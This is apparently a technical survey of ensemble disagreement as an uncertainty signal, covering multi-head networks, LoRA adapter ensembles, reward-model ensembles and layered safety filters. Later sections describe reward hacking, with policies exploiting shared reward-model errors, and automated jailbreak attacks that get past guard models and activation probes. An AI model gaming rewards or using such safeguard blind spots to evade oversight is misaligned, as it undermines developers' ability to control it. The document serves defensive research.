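The new objective improved every figure for the three-network ensembles. Three networks with agree-disagree heads had a higher AUROC than five separate networks and used about 38% fewer parameters. They classified EuroSAT with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for the five networks. Gains were smaller for ResNet19-SNN, a convolutional spiking network, whose AUROC on UCM rose from 0.913 with plain heads to 0.927 with agree-disagree heads.

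Some of the disagreement in the three-network ensembles comes from the separately trained networks rather than the heads. The single-network row avoids this problem, but it has no matching result for plain heads. The top class probability of a single Spikformer had an AUROC of 0.895 on UCM, so the five heads clearly improved on it, but part of the gain could come from their hidden layer and new round of training.

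A score based on the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average in feature space was again competitive with the heads. It had an AUROC of 0.951 on UCM with one Spikformer, slightly above the five heads, but only 0.834 with ResNet19-SNN, compared with 0.908 for the heads.

Training for disagreement also changes what the disagreement measures. In the wide limit, ensemble members disagree where the training data do not determine the answer. Agree-disagree heads, by contrast, have learned to disagree on images whose features resemble those of blurred scenes, and they can detect other unfamiliar images only if this learned response generalizes to them.

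The new objective was less reliable on satellite images whose land-cover classes overlapped with those in EuroSAT. With three ResNet19-SNNs, it raised the AUROC from 0.897 to 0.906 but also raised the FPR95 from 0.360 to 0.395. Five separate networks had an FPR95 of 0.312. Anumasa and colleagues therefore present the method as an efficient way to increase useful disagreement, without claiming that it is better for every shift and threshold.

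### Giving each head a different input

Heads converge because they receive the same features and the same labels. MIMO (multi-input multi-output) changes this during training. Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020), in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, built a network with M inputs and M heads:

1. For each training step, draw M images independently and join them into one large input.
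2. Train each head to predict the label of its own image.
3. At test time, repeat the same image M times and average the heads' predictions.

During training, each head's image is drawn independently of the others, so the other images are useless to that head and it learns to ignore them. Features that serve one head do not help the rest. The network gradually divides into subnetworks that share its layers but use different neurons.

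Havasi and colleagues changed one input at a time and recorded the variance of each neuron's signal. Almost every neuron responded to only one of the inputs. The subnetworks also reached separate low-error regions of weight space, as separately trained networks do, while plain heads all reached the same region.

They compared several designs on the same large convolutional network. The table gives their description of how much members' predictions differed on CIFAR-10 test images, along with their CIFAR-100 results.

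| Design | Difference between members, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Log loss, CIFAR-100 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.63 |
| Three plain heads | Almost none | 79.5% | 0.834 | 0.64 |
| TreeNet, three members | Some, but still correlated | 80.8% | 0.777 | 0.96 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | Some, but still correlated | 81.5% | 0.740 | 2.55 |
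| MIMO, three members | As much as separate networks | 82.0% | 0.690 | 0.64 |
| Four separate networks | Standard of comparison | 82.7% | 0.666 | 2.54 |

Averaging plain heads did not improve accuracy, which is expected since the heads are nearly identical. MIMO achieved most of the deep ensemble's gain in a quarter of the time, with 0.03% more parameters than a single network.

MIMO lies outside the theory of Velikanov and colleagues because training removes the connections between a head and the other heads' images. Feature learning therefore keeps MIMO's heads different, although it makes plain heads alike. A network with a constant kernel could not remove these connections. For two joined images, the first-layer kernel is proportional to x₁·x₁′ + x₂·x₂′, which weights both images equally. The first head could still learn from many random pairs that the second image doesn't matter, but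 the kernel would keep weighting the two images equally.

Separate subnetworks have to divide the network's capacity. As Havasi and colleagues added heads, each head became less accurate, and the ensemble did best with two to four. A ResNet-50 was too small to hold two independent subnetworks for ImageNet, so they gave both heads the same image 60% of the time, which let the heads share features. As that percentage approached 100%, the heads became highly correlated and the benefit of averaging disappeared.

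At test time, MIMO also receives the same image at every input, which rarely happens in training. When training images are drawn independently from a set of 50,000, two inputs match only once in 50,000 pairs on average. This makes no difference if the subnetworks are fully separate, but any remaining connection between them would respond to an unfamiliar combination of inputs, even when the image itself is familiar.

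Havasi and colleagues measured diversity on ordinary test images and measured accuracy and calibration on shifted ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.153 for a single network, 0.112 for MIMO and 0.087 for four separate networks. The averaged predictions were better calibrated than the single network's, but these results do not show whether MIMO's members disagree more on images from unfamiliar classes.

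## Language models with several low-rank adapters

Separate training takes especially large amounts of compute and memory for large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, takes 25 GB to store. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute and memory needed to fine-tune such a model (train it further on a smaller dataset). It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter.

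For a pretrained weight matrix W with k inputs and d outputs, the corrected matrix is

W + αBA

Here A is an r × k matrix, B is a d × r matrix, and α is a fixed scale. The rank r is small, often 8. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and the model's predictions are exactly those of the pretrained model.

An adapter ensemble consists of several adapters trained on one frozen model. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, trained five on LLaMA-13B. Each adapter had about 6 million parameters and took up 30 MB.

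### Members that start as the same function

An adapter ensemble belongs to neither of the regimes that Velikanov and colleagues described, because it meets only one of the two conditions for independence. The adapters share only frozen weights, so training one cannot affect another, and the cross-member kernel is zero at any width. The second condition fails because all the members make the same predictions before fine-tuning, which makes their initial correlation 1.

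If all members start as the same function, they can differ only in their kernels and in the order of their training data. The argument below is an inference from the neural tangent kernel, not a published theorem about ensembles. It assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent and weight changes small enough that the model stays linear in them.

Let G(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to W, arranged as a matrix. The gradient with respect to B is αG(x)Aᵀ. The gradient with respect to A is αBᵀG(x), which is zero at the start because B is zero. A member's kernel is therefore

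Θ_A(x, x′) = α² ⟨G(x)Aᵀ, G(x′)Aᵀ⟩

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Each member compares inputs through its own random projection of the full gradients. As the rank grows, these comparisons approach those of the full gradients, apart from a constant factor. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used this to explain why LoRA can work as well as training all the weights. For an ensemble it is a drawback, because members with the same starting function and the same kernel end up with the same predictions.

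With the pretrained model as f₀, the earlier formula for a fully trained network becomes

f_A(x) = f₀(x) + Θ_A(x, X) Θ_A(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

Subtracting one member's prediction from another's cancels f₀(x) but not the labels Y. The difference is proportional to Y − f₀(X), the pretrained model's errors on the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model already fits those data, these errors are zero and all members make the same prediction on every input.

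A small example gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the model has one output and fixed features of length 1, and that the ensemble trains on one example, on which the pretrained model is wrong by e. If a test input's features have cosine c with the training input's features and A is Gaussian, the variance across fully trained members is

V(x) = e²(1 − c²) / (r − 2)

for any rank above 2. The factor 1 − c² matches the earlier example with independent members, so disagreement ranks inputs in the same way. Raising the rank from 8 to 64 makes it about ten times smaller without changing the ratio between inputs.

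Adapting many matrices has a similar effect to raising the rank, because their random projections average out. Wang and colleagues adapted two matrices in each of LLaMA-13B's 40 layers. If all 80 matrices contributed equally, rank 8 would behave roughly like rank 640 in the example, and the random A matrices would cause very little disagreement.

Training length has an unusual effect on disagreement, because adapters begin with none and at first disagree because some learn faster than others. The table follows the example for r = 8 and e = 1, with a familiar test input (c = 0.9) and an unfamiliar one (c = 0.1).

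| Average error left on the training example | Variance, familiar input | Variance, unfamiliar input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 0.0018 | 0.0011 | 0.6 |
| 41% | 0.033 | 0.045 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 0.031 | 0.140 | 4.5 |
| 0% | 0.032 | 0.165 | 5.2 |

Very early in training, the members disagree more on the familiar input than on the unfamiliar one, so a system that abstained when disagreement was high would wrongly reject the familiar input.

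Even after full training, this disagreement measures how differently fine-tuning has changed the members' predictions, not what the pretrained model lacks. If the full gradients at a test input have no overlap with those at the fine-tuning inputs in the layers after W, every member keeps the pretrained output at that input and the disagreement is zero, however unfamiliar the input is. Separate networks would still disagree there, because they would keep their different random outputs. Giving each adapter its own randomly initialized output layer would restore some initial differences, and the adapter ensemble of reward models in *RewardUQ* (2026) has separate output layers.

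### When fine-tuning is close to linear

Malladi and colleagues tested the linear approximation on 14 language tasks, using RoBERTa-base and 16 or 64 examples per class. They set three criteria for deciding whether a fixed kernel described fine-tuning: a kernel method had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, the linearized model had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel had to change little. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met all three.

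The wording of the prompt strongly affected how closely the kernel method matched plain gradient descent. For film reviews, where the prompt turned the task into filling in a natural missing word, gradient descent reached 89.0% accuracy with 16 examples per class and the kernel method reached 88.3%. For sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, the accuracies were 80.3% and 56.0%.

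Their theory explains this pattern. Fine-tuning becomes linear in the wide limit if a wide enough pretrained model already solves the prompted task almost perfectly. In that case, its errors on the fine-tuning data are small, and so is any disagreement that comes from the kernels. The approximation is therefore most reliable when it predicts the least disagreement between adapters.

A penalty can also keep fine-tuning close to linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) studied a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They proved that the distance the weights move by time t is at most proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which stays bounded, whereas without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to t. Their bound on the gap between the real and linearized predictions still grows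 with time, so the linear account is less well supported after long training, which is when it predicts the most useful disagreement.

### Rank and data order in trained models

The prediction about rank failed in the most direct test. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*) trained small models that predict text byte by byte. They froze the weights after 62.5% of the training run and trained two adapters on the remaining data. For comparison, they also continued training all the weights in two copies, using the remaining data in a different order for each.

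Disagreement here is the members' average loss minus the loss of their combined prediction, which is the average of their log-probabilities rescaled into a probability distribution. The difference is zero when the members agree. The table gives it as a percentage of the disagreement between two models trained separately from the start.

| Layer width | Adapters, rank 8 | Adapters, rank = width/8 | Adapters, rank = width/2 | All weights trained |
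|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 24.7 |
| 256 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 28.4 |
| 384 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.7 |
| 512 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 31.8 |
| 768 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 17.9 | 38.3 |

When the rank rises from 8 to 384 at width 768, the one-example formula predicts that disagreement will become 64 times smaller, but in the experiment it grew by about 75%. Disagreement fell steadily only in the narrowest model, and only slightly.

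The pairs in the last column suggest why. They had no random A matrices and started from identical weights, so only the order of the data could make them differ, yet they disagreed two to four times as much as most adapter pairs. In a linear model trained until it fits the data exactly, the order would not affect the final model. These models could not fit their stream of text exactly, and their training was probably not linear either. A higher rank may have let the adapters respond more like fully trained models, which would increase disagreement by more than the random matrices' contribution fell.

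Wang and colleagues similarly found that, on the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA, random A matrices alone or different data orders alone produced a useful ensemble, but data order contributed more. By contrast, for networks trained from scratch, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that changing the data order as well as the initialization added only about 4% to the disagreement.

The rank experiment is limited because each setting had only one pair of adapters, and because the adapters started with a fresh optimizer while the fully trained models kept theirs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also chose the learning rate on the smallest model in the table and used it for all the others, so their results do not show how the learning rate affects disagreement. In the linear account, a higher rate would only bring the members to the same end point sooner, unless it was too large for the approximation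 to hold.

They also tried to increase disagreement directly, by rewarding a fully trained copy for differing from the original. Disagreement rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' higher losses cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit to the combined prediction.

Different designs can also keep adapters from converging. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes five adapters that differ in rank, learning rate, training sample and the matrices they modify. Adapters on different matrices have different kernels even at high rank, so the linear account no longer predicts that they converge. Their disagreement also reflects how sensitive an answer is to the designer's choices, which is the paper's own interpretation.

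### Training length and unfamiliar questions

The prediction that disagreement starts at zero and grows fits the experiments better. Wang and colleagues found that stopping after one to three epochs, or strongly penalizing departures from the pretrained predictions, could eliminate the ensemble's benefit. They attribute this to members staying too close to the pretrained model.

Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, tracked the mutual information between five adapters on Mistral-7B over ten epochs. On CommonsenseQA, validation loss was lowest after the third epoch. After that, individual members became overconfident, but the ensemble's loss rose much less than theirs, so the members must have been confidently making different predictions. When they tested this ensemble on science and mathematics questions, disagreement after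 overfitting grew more on wrong answers than on right ones. Stopping training when accuracy is best may therefore not give the most useful disagreement.

Disagreement did not reliably identify unfamiliar questions. The ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA had an AUROC above 0.5, but not close to 1, for detecting questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The ensemble trained on MMLU's science and mathematics questions had an AUROC below 0.5, both for mutual information and for the entropy of the averaged prediction. Its members disagreed more on new science and mathematics questions than on social science or common-sense questions.

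Balabanov and Linander suggest that the science questions were harder for the model. This is plausible because they fine-tuned it on only 430 of them, while pretraining had exposed it to a vast range of other text. A language model may already be familiar with questions outside its fine-tuning set. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore shows that a threshold on disagreement may not detect a change of subject, but it does not by itself show that disagreement is a poor sign of ignorance.

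The probability of the top answer did no better in some of Wang and colleagues' tests, where its AUROC was around or below 0.5. They suspect that a model cannot flag questions from a new subject if it has also become better at answering them. Adapter ensembles did improve accuracy and calibration. With five members, they clearly outperformed Monte Carlo dropout, which was only slightly better than a single model. On CommonsenseQA, the adapter ensembles reached 83% accuracy, against 52% for an ensemble with only the output layer trained.

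However, good calibration on the fine-tuning task may not carry over to a new subject. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that C-LoRA, an adapter method, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.5 percentage points on the elementary science questions it was trained for and 30.3 points on physics questions.

### Detecting hallucinations

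A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or that the supplied text does not support. Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, compared three ways of detecting them with Mistral-7B, each with four members or samples:

- a BatchEnsemble whose members share one adapter and have their own scalings, centred on one
- an ensemble of separate adapters
- repeated sampling of answers from one model

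Scalings centred on one are typical of the collective regime. Arteaga and colleagues chose them because scalings close to zero destroyed the pretrained model's knowledge and produced nonsense.

They then trained simple classifiers to recognize hallucinations from entropy scores. In the faithfulness test, the model had to reply "I don't know" when a passage did not contain the answer, and in the test for factual errors, it answered MMLU questions. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome on MMLU, calculated from how often each model answered correctly.

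| Method | Faithfulness | Factual errors | Always guessing, factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Separate adapters | 92.5% | 73.9% | 55.4% |
| Repeated sampling | 92.1% | 69.6% | 56.3% |

Separate adapters gave the largest improvement over guessing for factual errors, at 18.5 percentage points. But they answered only 44.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.7% for the BatchEnsemble. Arteaga and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the very strong weight decay they applied to the adapters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing weights. When they trained the models only on answerable questions and tested them on unanswerable ones, all three methods were between 62% and 64% accurate.

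These results provide little evidence about disagreement. The classifiers used the entropy of the averaged prediction and the members' average entropy, each computed for the first token and as an average over the answer. Adding mutual information as a separate score made the classifiers less accurate, so Arteaga and colleagues left it out, but a classifier could still have reconstructed it by subtracting one entropy from the other. Arteaga and colleagues concluded that their ensemble members were not diverse enough to test whether disagreement identifies factual errors in particular.

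Entropy was often high at the first token. In one hallucinated answer, which named a park in Warsaw, it was 2.02 bits at the first token and 0.03 bits at the second, because the next token was nearly certain once the name had begun. Averaging entropy over a long answer can therefore hide high uncertainty at a single token.

### Disagreement between adapters and variation between samples

Repeated sampling and adapter disagreement measure different things. A language model chooses each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so one model can give different answers to the same question. The variation among those answers estimates the entropy of its predictions, but can't show whether another adapter trained on the same data would have predicted something else.

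Suppose that five adapters all give one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. Their disagreement is zero, but if each adapter samples one answer, there is a 91% chance that the five answers will not all match. Now suppose that one adapter is nearly certain of the first answer and another is nearly certain of the second. They disagree strongly, but sampling repeatedly from either one would suggest almost no uncertainty.

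*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures variation within one model by sampling five answers from it. To measure disagreement between models, it takes one answer from each of five adapters, always choosing the most probable next token so that sampling adds no randomness. In both cases it calculates semantic entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are after grouping them by meaning, so equivalent answers in different words count as agreement.

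If each adapter chooses its most probable token, two adapters that give an answer probabilities of 51% and 49% can produce different text, as if they disagreed completely. Their later predictions are hard to compare because each adapter is continuing a different text. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) avoids this by having every adapter score the same sampled answer and calculating mutual information at each token. In code, most tokens are indentation, brackets and keywords on which the adapters agree, so the average mutual information over a program can be small even if the adapters disagree at an important step.

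Neither sampling nor an ensemble of adapters reliably detects when the pretrained model is confidently wrong. Sampling will usually repeat the false answer, and all the adapters inherit it unless fine-tuning changes it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call such shared error invisible to an ensemble. Separately trained language models share less error, and at larger sizes their disagreement was a better predictor than a single model's entropy of how far a model was from a stronger reference model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not make that comparison for adapters, which disagreed only 9% to 18% as much as separately trained models.

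## Reward models and safety filters built on one base model

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and a safety filter decides whether to block a request or an answer. Developers usually build both from pretrained language models. Some combine several reward models or several filters and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

The earlier tests measured whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs, but a harmful request may closely resemble thousands of examples in the training data. If those examples were mislabeled, every member learns the same mistake, so disagreement stays low.

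### Lowering the score where members disagree

A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring y to y′ is

1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, or sample n answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-n). Both methods also favour answers that the reward model overrates. Overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when scores keep rising while real quality falls.

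*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In the invented example below, the multiple is 0.5 and only answer A is good.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
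| A, good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, overrated by one member | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C, overrated by all members | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the two cautious rules reverse that order. All three rank C above A because the members' scores contain no sign that C is bad.

*Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) comes closer to abstention. It sets the reward to zero when the standard deviation across members, a measure of their disagreement, exceeds a threshold.

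These rules need scores on a common scale, which the training loss does not guarantee. Adding 10 to one member's scores for every answer to a prompt changes none of its preferences, but makes it appear to disagree with the others. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centred on zero.

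Coste and colleagues replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. Each ensemble member was a separately fine-tuned copy of one pretrained model, with its own random output layer and data order. With 25% of the labels flipped, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved best-of-n results by up to about 75% over a single reward model. The cautious rules prevented overoptimization in best-of-n, but averaging the members' rewards did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

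This test was favourable in one respect, because the labels contained no systematic human bias for every member to learn. The large reward model defined quality, and the flipped labels had no consistent direction.

### Members that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also varied the pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, these models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

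The models differed much more on answers chosen by optimization. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice at 2.88 on average. Models from the same pretraining run scored that choice at 2.63, and models from other runs at 2.35. Two models from the same run picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models from different runs. Sharing a pretraining run therefore made the models more likely to overrate the same answers.

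The next table compares a single reward model with ensembles that average the scores of five reward models. A win means a larger reward model scored the chosen answer higher than one from the original language model. The last three rows give the larger model's average score for answers produced after reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty for moving away from the original language model.

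| Test | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, wins | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32, wins | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, 3-billion-parameter reward models | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Summaries, 770-million-parameter reward models | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| Summaries, 220-million-parameter reward models | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

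Different pretraining seeds helped in every row, but barely in the third. The seeds also changed which sample of text each model saw, so the gain did not come only from random starting weights. With a penalty ten times stronger than in the last row, all three results were between −0.40 and −0.37. The weaker penalty let the language model exploit even the more diverse ensemble.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from averaging rather than from penalizing disagreement. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the win rate of the largest pretraining ensemble from 90.0% to 89.5% on summaries and from 81.6% to 79.7% on assistant replies. The subtraction helped slightly with the smallest models on summaries.

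All the members shared some errors. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, about half of its replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. In a separate task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Even members with different pretraining rewarded these changes, so neither the average score nor the disagreement exposed the problem.

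### Why independent members can share an error

The members that Coste and colleagues trained meet the two earlier conditions for independence in the constant-kernel limit. They share no trained weights, and random output layers with mean zero give them uncorrelated starting scores. But this independence applies only to what is random in each member. In the earlier formula for one training input, a fully trained member predicts f₀(x) + q(y′ − f₀(x′)), where q is a ratio of kernel values. The untrained function f₀ differs between members, but qy′ is the same for all of them, because the label y′ comes from the shared data and q comes from the pretrained features. If qy′ is wrong at x, averaging more members converges on the wrong value, and their disagreement does not reveal the error because qy′ cancels when their predictions are compared. Different pretraining can change q and so expose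 some of these errors, but it cannot correct a bias in y′. This is an inference from the limit, which assumes squared loss, so it describes real reward models only roughly.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes a similar point without assuming anything about the network. Suppose each member's error on an answer is c + uₘ, where c is common to all members and uₘ is independent for each. With M members, the variance of the mean score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/M, while the expected disagreement is (M − 1)/M × Var(u). The table applies these formulas to five members whose individual errors have variance 1.

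| Shared part of the error variance | Error variance of the mean score | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The ensemble with the least disagreement has the least reliable mean. Low disagreement therefore can't show that one ensemble is safer than another, though it may still help rank answers within a single ensemble.

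No calculation on the scores alone can recover the shared error. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a test that the answer must pass. Afrin and Shihab add that random noise in the outside measure looks exactly like shared error. They propose using two measures with independent errors, so that the noise cancels on average.

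Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as independently drawn reward models are added to an ensemble, the language model's expected true reward approaches the value it would have if trained on their average score. Training on that average gives the ideal result if the average is unbiased. Otherwise, a larger ensemble reproduces the average's bias more exactly.

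### Heads and adapters on a shared model

A reward-model ensemble needs much less compute when its members share one base model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten reward heads to Gemma-2B-IT and froze everything below them, which left 20,480 trainable parameters. With so few parameters, the heads may converge on the same scores, as linear heads on frozen features tend to do. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which adapter ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than linear-head ensembles.

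*RewardUQ* compared heads with hidden layers, adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a single Bayesian linear head. Each method gave an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which together define an interval r ± βu, where β sets the width. A comparison between two answers counted as confident if their intervals did not overlap. A system could abstain on the other comparisons, so this evaluation is close to the use of disagreement relevant here.

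No method was best throughout, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Heads on frozen features did well when the starting model had already been fine-tuned for reward modelling on about 26 million preference pairs, but adapters and dropout did better when it was a general language model. Adding more heads can't repair features that don't represent what people value.

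The Bayesian linear head computes uncertainty without an ensemble, as u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the answer's feature vector and H summarises the feature differences in the training pairs. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction that those pairs rarely covered. This method had the highest ranking score in most settings, though the ensemble of heads beat it on one training dataset, UltraFeedback. Disagreement between heads was therefore often not the best measure of uncertainty, even when both methods used the same features. *RewardUQ* did not train language models against these scores, so it does not show which method best prevents reward hacking.

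Giving the members different data can also preserve disagreement among them. *POETS* (2026) trained an ensemble of language-model policies, rather than reward models, with adapters on one shared model. Randomly weighting the training examples separately for each member was essential for diversity, whereas resampling the data made deep ensembles worse in the original deep-ensemble experiments. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 also increased disagreement, again the opposite of what the linear account of adapters predicts. Neither change adds information missing from the shared data.

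### Errors shared by separately trained models

Using models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture were more likely to make the same mistakes, but so were more accurate models in general. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimation, the errors of models from the same family were not measurably more correlated than those of other models. Across four datasets, the errors of single answers from different models had correlations of 0.37 to 0.60.

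Shared errors reduce the accuracy of a majority vote more than they reduce the value of disagreement as a warning. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

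The majority was therefore wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6%, so at least one model gave the right answer in about 90% of the majority's errors. A system that abstained whenever any model disagreed would have caught those errors, but it would also have abstained on every question where the majority was right and a weak model was wrong. The figures do not show how often that happened.

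### Layered safety filters

Developers often place several filters around one language model, hoping that a harmful request that passes one will be stopped by another. If two filters let through shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful requests, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail on a share

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 5.5% if ρ were 0.5.

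Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured this for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B. The safeguards included a separate guard model trained to recognise harmful text, two probes (small classifiers that read Vicuna's internal activations) and a filter based on Vicuna's word probabilities. An automated attack, designed with knowledge of each safeguard, tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

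In the first measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard with prompts designed against it, then correlated which requests succeeded across pairs of safeguards. For pairs without the guard model, the correlations ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered. Accounting for differences in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards, and the experiment could not show that any pair failed together because of how its members worked.

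Next, every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts. The word-probability filter and one probe blocked none of them, so their failures had a correlation of 1 regardless of whether they rely on similar information. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the unprotected model in such tests, because it makes inactive filters easy to recognise.

The third measurement was the share of attacks on the assembled system that succeeded. The table gives this share, which was 0.74 for the unprotected model. The predicted share is the fraction of requests that got past every safeguard when each was tested alone.

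| Safeguards | Strongest one alone | Prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six, without the guard model | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| All seven | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Six safeguards together performed better than the best single one, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted from separate tests. The guard model provided nearly all of the full system's protection. The full system also refused 83% of harmless requests from a matched set, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate tests.

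Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test disagreement as a reason for human review, but their counts show a problem with using it that way. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 shared prompts and the word-probability filter blocked none, so the two disagreed on 98% of them. Sending those disagreements to a person would have caught the same 786 prompts that the guard model had already blocked. The filters disagreed because one was much stronger than the other, and their disagreement added no information about uncertainty.

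### Deliberately chosen inputs

An attacker who can test many inputs may find some that every member wrongly accepts. Agreement on these inputs is not evidence of safety, because the attacker selected for it. If the members use the same features, a change that hides the harm in those features can affect all of them.

The middle-layer probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of the 100 unaltered harmful requests, but it blocked none of the 300 attack prompts. A safeguard's measured strength also depends on the attack used to test it. The first attack got past the guard model in 3% of attempts, while a second type did so in 19%, using about a thirtieth as many trials.

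Combining different sources of evidence can still help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) paired a probe on the protected model's activations with a small external classifier. The pair had a substantially lower attack success rate than either part alone, and outperformed a pair of external classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. This supports using ensemble members that can observe different things, which different random initializations do not provide. However, the gain came from combining the scores, not from abstaining when they differed.

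### Sending uncertain cases to review

Many production-style systems pass difficult cases to a second stage without using ensemble disagreement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on one probe's score and sends the cases between them to a language model that takes more compute to run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also forwards the cases where a probe is least certain, and found that the combination did better than either stage alone at various compute budgets. It suggests human review as another second stage. An ensemble would have to improve on this single-score rule to justify its extra compute.

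Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used ensemble disagreement to try to find the quarter of 1,000 online comments on which human annotators disagreed most. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano five different prompts, each emphasising a concern such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and asked whether to keep or remove each comment. The ensemble members had identical weights, so their disagreement showed how much a decision depended on the prompt.

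| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One member's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Agreement among ten samples from one member | 0.64 |
| Split in the five members' votes | 0.66 |
| Votes combined with the similarity of the written reasons | 0.72 |

The last score separates cases where members produced similar reasons but different decisions from cases where they interpreted the comment differently. It worked best, but it predicts which comments people will dispute, and people may not dispute a plainly dangerous comment.

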